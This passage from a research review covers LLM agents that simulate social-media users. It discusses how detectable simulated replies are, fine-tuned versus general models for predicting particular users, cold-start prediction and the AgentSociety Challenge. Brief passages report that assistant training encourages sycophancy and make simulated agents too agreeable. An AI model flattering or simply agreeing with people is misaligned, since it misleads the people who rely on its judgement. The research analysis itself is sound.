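On Weibo, the hybrid needed 63 model calls and 6.5 seconds per post, while AgentSociety needed about 12,500 calls and almost four minutes. YuLan-OneSim, another simulator with an agent for every user, took more than six hours per post and found 3% of the people who engaged.

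Even the hybrid missed almost three-quarters of the people who engaged on Weibo and more than 90% on the other two. It also depends on cascades that people produced under the platform's existing feed, so its predictions may not hold once the platform changes how it ranks posts.

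## Whether simulated posts read like human ones

The comparisons with platform logs mostly counted posts, reposts and users, so a simulated platform could match them with posts that no real user would write. Two studies from November 2025 tested the text itself. In one, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) told simulated replies from human ones with 70% to 80% accuracy, even after the researchers had tried hard to make the replies more human. In the other, though, people shown a real and a generated Reddit conversation mistook the generated one for the real one 39% of the time.

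### Replies that a classifier can spot

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) collected replies by 250 users of X, 492 users of the Reddit forum r/politics and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky for *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, write one-sentence replies to the same messages in the same users' style. The models date from 2023 to 2025. Eight were small: Apertus 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B, a compact DeepSeek-R1, and two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The ninth was Llama 3.1 70B.

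The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated replies, so that guessing would score 50%. When the prompt contained only a persona, the classifier's accuracy never fell below 85%. The table shows how accuracy changed as they added further steps.

| Step | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Describing the user in a persona | Little change, sometimes slightly higher |
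| Adding ten of the user's earlier replies | 2 to 6 points lower |
| Adding the user's earlier posts on related subjects | 2 to 10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning the model on the platform's replies | Mixed |
| Generating 20 replies and keeping the most human-looking | Usually 5 to 10 points lower |

Real examples of a user's writing helped much more than a description of it. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than the small models.

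A second classifier, which used only features that people can interpret, showed which features distinguished simulated replies from human ones. Toxicity was among the most useful on all three platforms. The number of hashtags and emojis also helped on X, as did reply length and word length on Bluesky and Reddit. After calibration, hashtags and emojis mattered less, average word length became the most useful feature, and toxicity became more important on X and Reddit. Differences in emotional language were also hard to remove.

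Making replies harder to detect also moved them further from what the user had written. The median similarity in meaning fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. Picking the closest of 20 replies raised it to 0.32 on X and 0.36 on Reddit, but a simulator of future behaviour has no real reply to compare against. The closest reply was also the most human-looking one only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A method that makes simulated users sound human may therefore not help predict a particular user's replies.

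### Conversations that fool people

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered study with human judges. The researchers took 14 Reddit posts from December 2023, on subjects such as food, sport and relationships, and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite the discussion below each one. The generated version kept the real thread's structure, usernames and approximate word counts, so only the text differed. They told the model to behave like a Reddit user but gave it no persona or examples.

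Participants saw the two versions side by side, with between one and 16 comments, and chose the one they thought was human. The 203 people who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices and got 61% right. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 (56%), and longer threads were not reliably easier. The 39% error rate is close to the 41% for GPT-3's threads in *Social Simulacra*, although the two studies used different threads and prompts. Copying the structure also helped the models, because a free-running simulation has to produce a realistic thread length and shape itself.

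Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, and analysed the answers of the 58 who had chosen correctly at least 80% of the time. Of these, 83% mentioned style, such as polished or formal wording, excessive politeness, or a lack of slang and humour. About one in five mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement. Some complained that the AI comments were longer, although the word counts were about the same.

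These 58 participants, who each got at least five of six choices right, may not have been better judges than the rest. If everyone had the same 61% chance of getting each choice right, about 25% of participants would do that well by luck, and 29% did. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what people look for than of what distinguishes the two kinds of text.

### Why people and classifiers disagree

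A classifier is trained on thousands of labelled replies before the test and can combine many weak clues. One such clue is a slightly higher average word length, which doesn't help a human reader but is useful to a program that has learned how word lengths vary in both kinds of text. The participants had no such training and judged whether a conversation seemed plausible.

The two percentages understate the gap, because choosing between two conversations is easier than judging one alone. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, 61% correct when choosing between two conversations corresponds to about 58% when judging one, while the classifiers reached 70% to 80% on single replies. But the studies used different models and prompts, and neither gave the same text to both kinds of judge, so differences in the text may explain some of the gap.

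Newer LLMs can detect AI writing without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The newest models also still have recognizable styles. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of the stories and articles written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. However, the documents in the detection test averaged about 750 words, and a one-line reply gives a detector much less text to judge.

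### Reactions to Spanish news

Measuring how easily simulated posts can be detected does not show whether a simulated audience is too friendly or too hostile. *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared 58,555 real reactions to 5,631 Spanish news items from January 2021 with the same number of replies from each of five LLMs. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, wrote as invented users with an age, occupation, personality and interests. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on Spanish posts and replies and repeated the test.

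| | Hateful, prompted | Hateful, fine-tuned | Negative, prompted | Negative, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reactions | 4.03% | – | 62.6% | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 0.02% | 2.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3 | 0.002% | 2.59% | 27.9% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 5.50% | 41.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 0.01% | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.01% | 0.04% | 70.8% | 73.0% |

The five prompted models wrote 292,775 replies, of which only eight were hateful. At the human rate, about 11,800 would have been. Refusals do not explain this, because Buitrago López and colleagues replaced models that refused too often with less restricted versions.

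Llama and the larger Mistral wrote more negative replies than people did, but hardly any hateful ones. GPT-OSS's replies were positive 93% of the time, compared with 9% for people. All five models wrote more positive replies and fewer neutral ones than people did. The prompt may have contributed, since its examples of emotions an agent might express were enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt and surprise, but not anger.

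Fine-tuning brought Qwen3 and Mistral 7B much closer to people in tone but barely changed the hate rate of the other three models. It shifted GPT-OSS from too positive to too negative. Hateful replies were deliberately added to the fine-tuning data and made up 5.9% of the examples, so Mistral's 5.5% hate rate may largely reflect that choice.

People labelled the real comments, but an automatic detector labelled the simulated ones. On human comments, the detector found 46% of the hateful ones, and 60% of the comments it flagged were hateful. It therefore flags only about three-quarters as many comments as people do ($0.46/0.60$), and would flag roughly 3% of the real comments. Compared with that rate, Qwen3 comes very close after fine-tuning, and Mistral 7B overshoots by more than the table shows. The detector's errors are far too small to explain eight hateful replies.

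### What assistant training changes

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from the web and other sources, including arguments and insults. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train it on examples of helpful answers and reward the answers that human raters prefer. This teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid offence, but also encourages sycophancy, the excessive agreeableness already seen in Smallville. Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens to Agents* that sycophancy is a particular problem when simulating people who hold on to controversial views under social pressure.

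The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing models before and after post-training. In Pagan and colleagues' test, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were harder to detect than their instruction-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on real replies tended to make the instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it often made the base models easier to detect. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, also found that fine-tuning helped an instruction-following model, Qwen3 8B. With prompting alone, its replies on X expressed more positive emotion than people's. Training on 5,000 examples brought its language closer to theirs in English and German.

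The effect extends beyond writing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict people's responses in hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer assistants may therefore be more capable without being better stand-ins for people. The training objective seems to be the cause, because fine-tuning a model on human responses improved its predictions even for experiments outside its training data.

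*SimBench* (2025) reports that base models reproduce the spread of human answers more accurately than instruction-tuned models on questions where people disagree, but less accurately where people largely agree. Contentious threads are closer to the questions where people disagree.

Recent models can also be too harsh. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comment on 2,194 Reddit posts about COVID news from 2020. When the model saw only the article, 35% of its comments were sarcastic, compared with 22% of popular human ones. It also reacted too negatively to stories that people had received positively or neutrally. Its comments had 112 different tones, while the same number of top-voted human comments had 206.

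Telling the model which subreddit it was writing for, and having it reason about the community first, brought sarcasm down to 22.5%, which was the right amount overall. But the sarcasm was in the wrong places, and the model matched the tone of real comments on individual posts slightly less often than when it was given only the subreddit's name (31% against 34%). Politeness alone therefore doesn't describe the problem. A model asked for a "Reddit-style" comment may exaggerate what Reddit is known for, much as agents with toxic personas made the opening posts in the Voat copy too hostile.

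### Agents that talk each other into agreement

Assistant training may also affect where a discussion ends up. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents discuss 15 claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. Each agent had a persona and a starting opinion from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and gave its own opinion. Each group's starting opinions had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

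Some groups were also instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's beliefs and discount the rest. The strong version of the instruction was to "completely dismiss" information that contradicted the agents' beliefs.

| Claim | Confirmation bias in the prompt | Final average | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
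| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the instruction, agents moved towards the accurate view, even those whose persona rejected it. They became almost unanimous in rejecting false scientific claims, with an average of −1.70 and a standard deviation of 0.27. Sycophancy alone does not explain this, because agents that simply agreed with the last speaker would have settled on the false view about as often as the true one. What the model had learned about the facts, or about which views are acceptable, also influenced the group. Accuracy is not the full explanation either, because the agents rejected false claims more firmly than they accepted true ones. The prompts attributed every claim to "Theory XYZ", and a cautious model may be less likely to endorse an unfamiliar theory.

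The strong instruction kept opinions about as spread out as they were at the start. This is a weak form of realism, since the prompt told the agents not to change their minds. Chuang and colleagues compared the results with earlier mathematical models of opinion, not with groups of people, so how stubborn the agents should be remains unknown.

The pull towards correct answers persists in more recent work. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families move beyond the range of their starting opinions, towards the correct answer, which could not happen if they only averaged one another's views. On questions without a correct answer, such as gun control, the model's own leaning can have a similar effect, as in Piao and colleagues' simulation, where opinions drifted left.

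### When style matters

Style matters most when researchers measure the text or when other agents react to it. A platform that tested a hate-speech filter on the prompted Spanish models would find almost no hate speech to filter, and might conclude that the filter was unnecessary. Studies of persuasion or polarization can also mislead, because agents that agree too easily make every argument look effective. A bot detector trained on simulated posts may learn to recognize only one model's average word length.

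Style matters less in prototypes such as SimReddit and in simulations where agents only like, share or follow. In the second case, researchers can fill the feed with real posts, so errors in generated text do not build up from one agent to the next. They still have to compare the agents' choices with people's, because a model that writes too agreeably may also like too many posts.

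## Predicting what particular X users write: general models against fine-tuned ones

A simulated reply can sound human without resembling what the person it imitates would have written. Researchers can test how well a model imitates a particular user by hiding one of the user's real replies and having the model predict it, usually from earlier replies. Most of the studies below compare a general model, which gets its information about the user from the prompt, with a model fine-tuned on data from the platform. Fine-tuned models usually come closer to the real reply, though the simplest kind of fine-tuning improves style much more than content.

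### An error score beside every finding

Münker and colleagues, who model users' messages with the function $b$ and the platform's ranking with the function $r$, add a loss, or error score, for each:

$$L_b\bigl(\hat m^{\,i}_{t+1},\ m^{\,i}_{t+1}\bigr) \qquad\qquad L_r\bigl(\hat M^{\,i}_{t},\ \tilde M^{\,i}_{t}\bigr)$$

$L_b$ compares the message that the model predicts for user $i$ with the message the user sent next. $L_r$ compares the simulated feed with the feed the user received. Münker and colleagues want researchers to report both losses, as a kind of confidence score, with every result they measure in the simulation, such as the amount of hate speech under a new ranking rule.

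This would clearly improve on current practice, because readers could see when a striking result came from simulated users who write nothing like real ones. But the losses are only a rough guide, since errors common to both ranking rules can cancel out, and a simulator that predicts messages well under the existing feed can predict them badly under a new one. Münker and colleagues estimate only $b$, so they cannot report $L_r$.

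### Politicians and their repliers

Münker and colleagues used data from political discussions on X in the first half of 2023. Members of the US and German national parliaments wrote the posts (930,000 in English and 155,000 in German), and ordinary users wrote the replies (17.8 million in English and 185,000 in German). The researchers removed reposts, messages with links and anything shorter than 32 characters. They then kept only the most active users, to have enough examples of each person's writing for the model.

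The model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a very small model. To predict a post, it got the politician's name and party and a topic. To predict a reply, it got the post and examples of the user's earlier replies. The researchers tested it both with prompting alone and after fine-tuning.

They measured word overlap with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that researchers originally developed for machine translation:

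$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the prediction that also occur in the real text, and $B$ is a penalty for predictions that are too short. Suppose the real reply is "this is a bad idea" and the model predicts "this is a great idea". Four of the five words match, as do two of the four pairs and one of the three triples. With the usual correction for sequences that have no match, the score is about 0.53, although the prediction means the opposite. "Terrible plan" would score close to zero, although it expresses the same opinion as the real reply. BLEU therefore measures similarity of opinion only indirectly, through wording.

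In the table, the first number in each cell is for prompting and the second for fine-tuning. A lower distance in meaning is better. The last column gives the correlation between a classifier's hate-speech scores for the real and the predicted messages.

| Task | BLEU | Distance in meaning | Correlation of hate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 → 0.085 | 2.02 → 1.46 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
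| English replies | 0.019 → 0.239 | 2.01 → 1.43 | 0.23 → 0.50 |
| German posts | 0.009 → 0.025 | 2.53 → 1.50 | 0.23 → 0.48 |
| German replies | 0.005 → 0.021 | 3.86 → 2.89 | 0.16 → 0.04 |

Fine-tuning helped most with English replies, where BLEU rose more than twelvefold. For German replies, the score stayed so low and varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.031) that the improvement may be due to chance. Münker and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that language models are trained on much more English text than German. The English data also contained almost 100 times as many replies as the German data.

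The hate-speech results follow no clear pattern. Fine-tuning improved the match for English replies and German posts but worsened it for English posts and German replies. The correlations varied widely between repetitions, and the classifier was built for English, so the German figures mean little. A platform could not rely on either version of the model to predict which users will turn abusive.

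The choice of users also limits what the results show. Very active users matter a great deal to any simulated discussion, since a few people write much of what appears on a platform. But most people seldom reply, and these tests show nothing about how well a model would predict them. They may be harder to predict, because they leave fewer examples to learn from. (Users with almost no history are a separate problem.)

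### Whether a user replies at all

Before a simulator writes a reply, it has to decide whether the user would reply. For this decision Münker and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of an existing language encoder, and tested it on 500 posts that users had answered and 500 that they had not. It was right 97% of the time in English and about 70% in German, where guessing would give 50%. (The F1 scores, which balance missed replies against false alarms, were 0.972 and 0.703.)

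The nearly perfect English result came from a test that was easier than the real task. Münker and colleagues assumed that users who had not answered a post had chosen to ignore it, but many of them had probably never seen it. The classifier may have learned which politicians or subjects a user follows, which is less useful for predicting which posts in that user's feed they will answer.

Real feeds are also much less balanced than the test. If a user replies to 10 of every 1,000 posts, the English classifier would catch nearly all 10, but at its measured error rate it would also predict replies to about 28 of the other 990. Roughly three in four predicted replies would be false, so a simulation built on this classifier would generate far too many replies unless the researchers adjusted its threshold.

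### Descriptions and past comments

An overlapping team, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*. In their task, Conditioned Comment Prediction, a model is given a post or news article and some information about a user, and predicts that user's comment. They tested three models with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral) on X in English and German, and on the comment pages of RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. In each language they trained the models on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 who were not in the training data.

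The researchers varied the information they gave the model about each user: up to 29 past comments, each with the post it answered; a biography that a much larger model had written from those comments; both; or neither. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 in English. Length is relative to that of the real comment, and distance in meaning runs from 0 to 2, a different scale from the previous table's.

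| Information about the user | Length, prompted | Distance, prompted | Length, fine-tuned | Distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 0.615 | 1.00 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.91 | 0.513 | 0.94 | 0.407 |
| Past comments | 1.12 | 0.428 | 1.09 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.11 | 0.420 | 0.96 | 0.397 |

Given only a user's biography, the prompted model wrote comments almost five times too long. A biography can describe someone as a sarcastic conservative, but it does not show how short their comments are. Giving the model the user's past comments corrected the length and brought the meaning much closer to that of the real comments. Adding a biography to the past comments made little difference, and almost none after fine-tuning.

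But most of the improvement may have little to do with the individual. The fine-tuned model with no information about the user came as close (0.418) as the prompted model with all of it (0.420). It had learned how people on X reply in general, and adding each user's own comments lowered the distance by only another 0.02. The comments in the prompt may help in much the same way, by showing the model what a reply on X looks like. Putting a different user's comments in the prompt would test this, but Schwager and colleagues did not try it.

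### Better form and worse content

Fine-tuning helped less in German than in English, and in Luxembourgish it made some results worse. The figures are again for Llama 3.1 before and after fine-tuning, with both kinds of information in the prompt.

| Language | Length | BLEU | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.11 → 0.96 | 0.053 → 0.083 | 0.420 → 0.397 |
| German | 1.21 → 0.92 | 0.065 → 0.095 | 0.509 → 0.504 |
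| Luxembourgish | 1.29 → 0.90 | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.579 → 0.605 |

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning moved all three models' comments further from what users had meant, although it brought them closer to the right length. The change in length was largest for Ministral, whose comments went from three times too long to about right. A measure of meaning designed for Luxembourgish also showed the comments moving further from what users had meant. Schwager and colleagues conclude that the models learned the outward form of Luxembourgish comments without understanding enough of the language to get the content right. But the three datasets differ in more than language. RTL's commenters respond to news articles under moderation, and their comments may be harder to predict.

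BLEU rose about as much for German as for English in this study, which had the same number of training users for both languages. The earlier study's failure on German replies was therefore probably due partly to its smaller German dataset or smaller model.

The English scores are harder to reconcile. The best English BLEU in this study is 0.083, about a third of the 0.239 that Münker and colleagues reached for English replies with a smaller model. One likely reason is that Schwager and colleagues tested on new users, while the earlier study held back individual messages and does not describe holding back whole users. A model trained on an account may learn its favourite phrases, and very active users may well repeat themselves. If so, 0.083 is a better guide to how a simulator would do on most users, since the 0.239 reflects its performance on a few heavy users in its training data.

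A model can match the style of X and still misrepresent the user's opinion. In one printed example, someone complains about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user replies "Story of my life". The prompted model gives a bland reply, "That is annoying". The fine-tuned model writes "You should be grateful you have a job", which sounds more like X but takes the opposite side from the real user.

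Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, found the same problem on a larger scale, using six datasets that included YouTube comments on news, Reddit threads about personal dilemmas and replies to political blogs. An LLM judge scored each prediction from 0 to 100 on how well it made the same points as the real response. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 9.5 before fine-tuning and 6.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model copied users' tone well but wrote too much and often expressed the opposite opinion.

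Wu and colleagues therefore trained the model differently. It first stated the user's likely stance, emotions, goals and similar attributes, and the training rewarded statements that agreed with the real response. This raised the average score to 13.2 out of 100. In a separate test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. They rated this model's reply the most similar to their own 41% of the time, against 31% for the untrained model. These results are encouraging, but the average score is still poor for predicting what a particular person will say.

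These results do not contradict the gains in the two X studies. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the exact words of past replies, and BLEU measures how closely the wording matches. Because the same opinion can be worded in many ways, a model can get better at matching a user's wording without getting better at predicting their opinion.

### Whom a user answers, and how

Users also choose which post or comment to react to, and whether to write anything. In *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict these choices together with the text. They collected 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. For each action, the model receives the discussion so far, a profile of 41 traits that another model inferred from the user's history, and the user's five past actions most relevant to the discussion. It predicts which post or comment the user reacts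 to, then whether they comment, like or repost, and then any text they write.

The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3.5 in two stages. First, they had a teacher model write plausible reasoning that led to each user's real action, and trained the simulator to produce both the reasoning and the action. In the second stage, they trained the simulator to prefer the better of two complete answers, with extra weight on choosing the right action. They tested it on people who were not in the training data and gave the general models the same profiles and histories. Another LLM judged the quality of the text.

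| Model | Right target | Right action | Text quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.8% | 51.6% | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 48.2% | 59.5% | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.9% | 56.6% | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, fine-tuned | 65.3% | 71.4% | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2% | 63.7% | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 66.1% | 54.3 |

The larger fine-tuned model beat every general model on all three measures. The smaller one improved a lot but stayed behind GPT-5.4, so fine-tuning did not make up for every difference in size. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on users' actions without the reasoning, its text improved but its choice of action got slightly worse (49.2%).

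The 71.4% is hard to interpret because the comparison includes no baseline that always predicts the most common action. The model also cannot predict that a user will do nothing. The platforms' data record what people did but not what they saw and ignored, so every test case is a moment when the user acted. These users, with about 950 recorded actions each, are again far more active than most.

Zhang and colleagues also had groups of simulated users continue real discussions. In the real discussions, 4% of the pairs of people who interacted replied to each other. The figure was 12% for the fine-tuned model, 18% for GPT-5.4, 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fine-tuned model came closest, but its figure was still about three times the real rate. GPT-5.4 was slightly closer than the fine-tuned model to the real discussions in how far attention concentrated on a few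 users.

### What a fitted model gives up

A researcher can ask a general model how a user would react to a new warning label, a video or a survey question without collecting new training data, but its answers tend to resemble those of a generic person. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with long records of real people's behaviour, and found that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 drifted towards a "positive average person". Their simulations lost individual differences, rare behaviour and negative interactions.

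A fine-tuned model does better on the platform, language and task in its training data. Fine-tuning on survey answers likewise helped Park and colleagues predict their interviewees' other answers. Münker and colleagues advise researchers to run a simulation only in the setting where they fitted and tested its parts. This advice is sensible, but the difference they cite between English and German does not quite prove the point, because they trained a separate model for each language and never tested either model in the other's setting.

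The available evidence on transfer covers fairly short moves:

- **New users of the same platform:** the gains survive, as both Schwager and Zhang and their colleagues found.
- **New communities on the same platform:** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model on 12 Reddit forums, rewarding replies that a judge could not tell from the user's own. They tested it on two other forums. People who saw the user's history chose its reply over the real one 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give. After ordinary fine-tuning the figure was 41%.
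- **A different kind of conversation:** the same team trained a simulator on open-ended chats with AI assistants and tested it on conversations about specific tasks. It matched the content of users' messages better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning (0.32 against 0.18). This test included no general model, so it cannot show whether the fitted one was still the better choice.
- **Another language:** Schwager and colleagues trained one model on all three languages together. It did as well as three separate models, but Luxembourgish gained nothing from the extra English and German data.

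None of these studies changed the platform. A model fitted to replies written under one ranking rule has partly learned what people say when that rule chooses the posts they see. A general model hasn't been fitted to those replies, but nobody has shown that it predicts behaviour under a new rule any better.

A model that writes convincingly as a particular user can also be used to impersonate that user, a risk that a vague persona does not carry. For this reason, Münker and colleagues kept their dataset and their models of individual users private, which they acknowledge makes their results harder to replicate. They see no way to resolve this conflict, because invented users would protect privacy but could not show that the simulation is realistic.

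### Whether larger models close the gap

Among small models, training on the task matters more than size. In Schwager and colleagues' English test, a fine-tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters came as close to users' meaning (0.420) as an untuned one 13 times larger (0.418). Fine-tuning the larger model lowered its score to 0.408. A partial comparison in *OdysSim* (2026) also supports this. A general Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters matched the wording of human text no better than the 8-billion version, and an 8-billion model trained to play the user's side of conversations gave the real text a higher probability than either.

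Larger increases in scale do help with many kinds of simulation. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) reports on 85 models trained with different amounts of computing power and 35 existing models of up to 70 billion parameters. More computing power improved predictions of opinions, behaviour and later events, but larger models were no better at reproducing some human biases, such as risk aversion. Improvement was also less reliable in areas with little data, so a bigger model may not solve the problem with Luxembourgish.

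In simulating social-media users, a model's size seems to help more with content than with style. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters sounded hardly more human than an 8-billion-parameter model that hadn't been fine-tuned, because they wrote long, hedged replies like an assistant's. But GPT-5 did especially well at covering what Reddit users had said, perhaps because a long reply makes more points and is therefore more likely to include the right ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 matched users' stance slightly better than the best fine-tuned model (69.3 against 68.9).

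In these comparisons, the strongest general models have overtaken small fine-tuned ones on some measures, but a fine-tuned model of moderate size still leads overall. The gap may have narrowed further, since none of the tests includes the general models released in autumn 2026. But newer assistants may not do better, because Binz and colleagues found that the training that makes models helpful can also make them less like people. It would be fairer to fine-tune one of the largest models on a platform's data and compare it with its untuned version. Zhang and colleagues did this with a 27-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuning raised accuracy by 15 points for actions and 17 for targets.

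## Users with little history: the cold-start problem in review and opinion prediction

Most of the people in the tests on X and Reddit post heavily, but they are a small part of the audience. *Decoding the Silent Majority* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of US adults which found that the most active 25% of Twitter users write 97% of the tweets. A researcher may be more interested in other people, such as those who joined last week, those who read every day but never post, or the future members of a platform that doesn't exist yet.

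Predicting the reviews and opinions of users with little history is known as the cold-start problem, a term from research on recommender systems. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in that field the term also covers new items that nobody has rated. Studies of simulated users often exclude the users with the least history. Schwager and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with fewer than four recorded interactions, because a model cannot reliably infer a pattern from so few.

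### How much one review is worth

Suppose a review site wants to predict the next star rating, from 1 to 5, by a user whose ratings so far average 2. The average over all users is 4. A simple compromise is

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{n \times \text{user mean} + 5 \times \text{global mean}}{n+5}$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings the user has given. The formula treats the global mean as if it were five extra reviews by this user. After one review the prediction is $(2+20)/6 = 3.67$, still close to everyone's average. After five it is 3, and after twenty it is $(40+20)/25 = 2.4$.

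Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the user's own average towards the global one. The best value to use in place of 5 depends on the site. It is the variance of one person's ratings around their own average, divided by the variance between people's averages. For example, variances of 1 and 0.2 give 5. The global mean should get less weight on a site where people's averages differ more.

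An LLM with a persona in its prompt in effect replaces the global mean with a starting value based on the profile. Suppose the profile describes a retired chef. If the LLM starts from 2.5, on the assumption that chefs are hard to please, the formula gives 2.42 after one review. If it starts from 5, on the assumption that retired people are generous, the formula gives 4.5. After twenty reviews the predictions are 2.1 and 2.6, so the starting value matters much less. It matters most for new users, where a well-informed assumption can improve predictions and a stereotype can distort them. The formula gives the starting value a fixed weight of 5, but nobody sets or can see the weight an LLM gives the profile, and that weight may change with the prompt.

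The model's prediction may also be little more than the average again. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality questionnaire scores from their writing. The average error was often low, but in many cases only because the predictions stayed near the population average or the model's own default. GPT-4 did somewhat better on certain traits. To test whether a simulator captures anything about individuals, researchers have to check its predictions for people who are far from average, such as the user who gives two stars.

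### The first few examples

Without past replies to imitate, the prompted Llama 3.1 8B in Schwager and colleagues' test on X wrote far too much, and it needed about five of them to settle down. The fine-tuned version did not have this problem, but its word overlap with the real replies kept rising up to the limit of 29 examples, so even a user with a few dozen recorded replies has not given the model everything it could use. (The number of test cases varied with the length of the history, so part of the rise may come from differences between the users.)

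Schwager and colleagues suggest that researchers who have no history for a user put other people's replies in the prompt as examples of the format, but they did not test this. The examples would probably correct the length of the simulated replies, but they cannot supply the user's opinions.

A single example can even mislead a model. In *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had models predict how X users reacted to popular tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Each user had reposted the tweet, quoted it with a comment, or written a new tweet on the same subject. The 3,990 cases were split equally among the three reactions, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

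| Information about the user | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| Profile | 42.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Profile and past reactions | 28.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |

Profiles improved all three models' predictions, but adding past reactions then made them worse. For users with one past reaction, GPT-4o-mini was right 19.6% of the time. Accuracy rose with more examples per user, and Qiu and colleagues think the models gave too much weight to one or two examples, as if the 5 in the formula were close to zero. But the users with one example were different people from those with five, and the three reactions may not have been equally common in each group, so this comparison could overstate or understate the effect of the examples by an unknown amount.

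The same past reactions improved the text GPT-4o-mini wrote. Its posts matched the stance of the real ones 63% of the time, up from 50% with the profile alone. For choosing the action, a fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, was right 57% of the time, more often than any of the three LLMs. A designer may therefore want to include a user's history when the simulator writes a post, but leave it out or use a small trained classifier when it chooses the action.

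### The AgentSociety Challenge

Review sites are convenient for studying cold start because each review includes a rating that researchers can compare with a simulator's prediction. *AgentSociety Challenge* (2025), by Yan, Shang and colleagues, describes a competition that used data from Yelp, Amazon and the book site Goodreads. It attracted 295 teams, which made more than 1,400 submissions in 37 days.

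In the user-modelling track, a team's agent received a user and an item, looked up earlier reviews, and produced the star rating and review that the user would write. The organizers scored the ratings by mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \hat{s}_i - s_i \rvert$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted rating and $s_i$ the real one. An agent that predicts 4 for three people who gave 5, 4 and 1 has errors of 1, 0 and 3, an average of 1.33. Software scored the text, with half the weight on whether it covered the same topics as the real review and a quarter each on emotion and sentiment. The final score averaged the rating and text scores.

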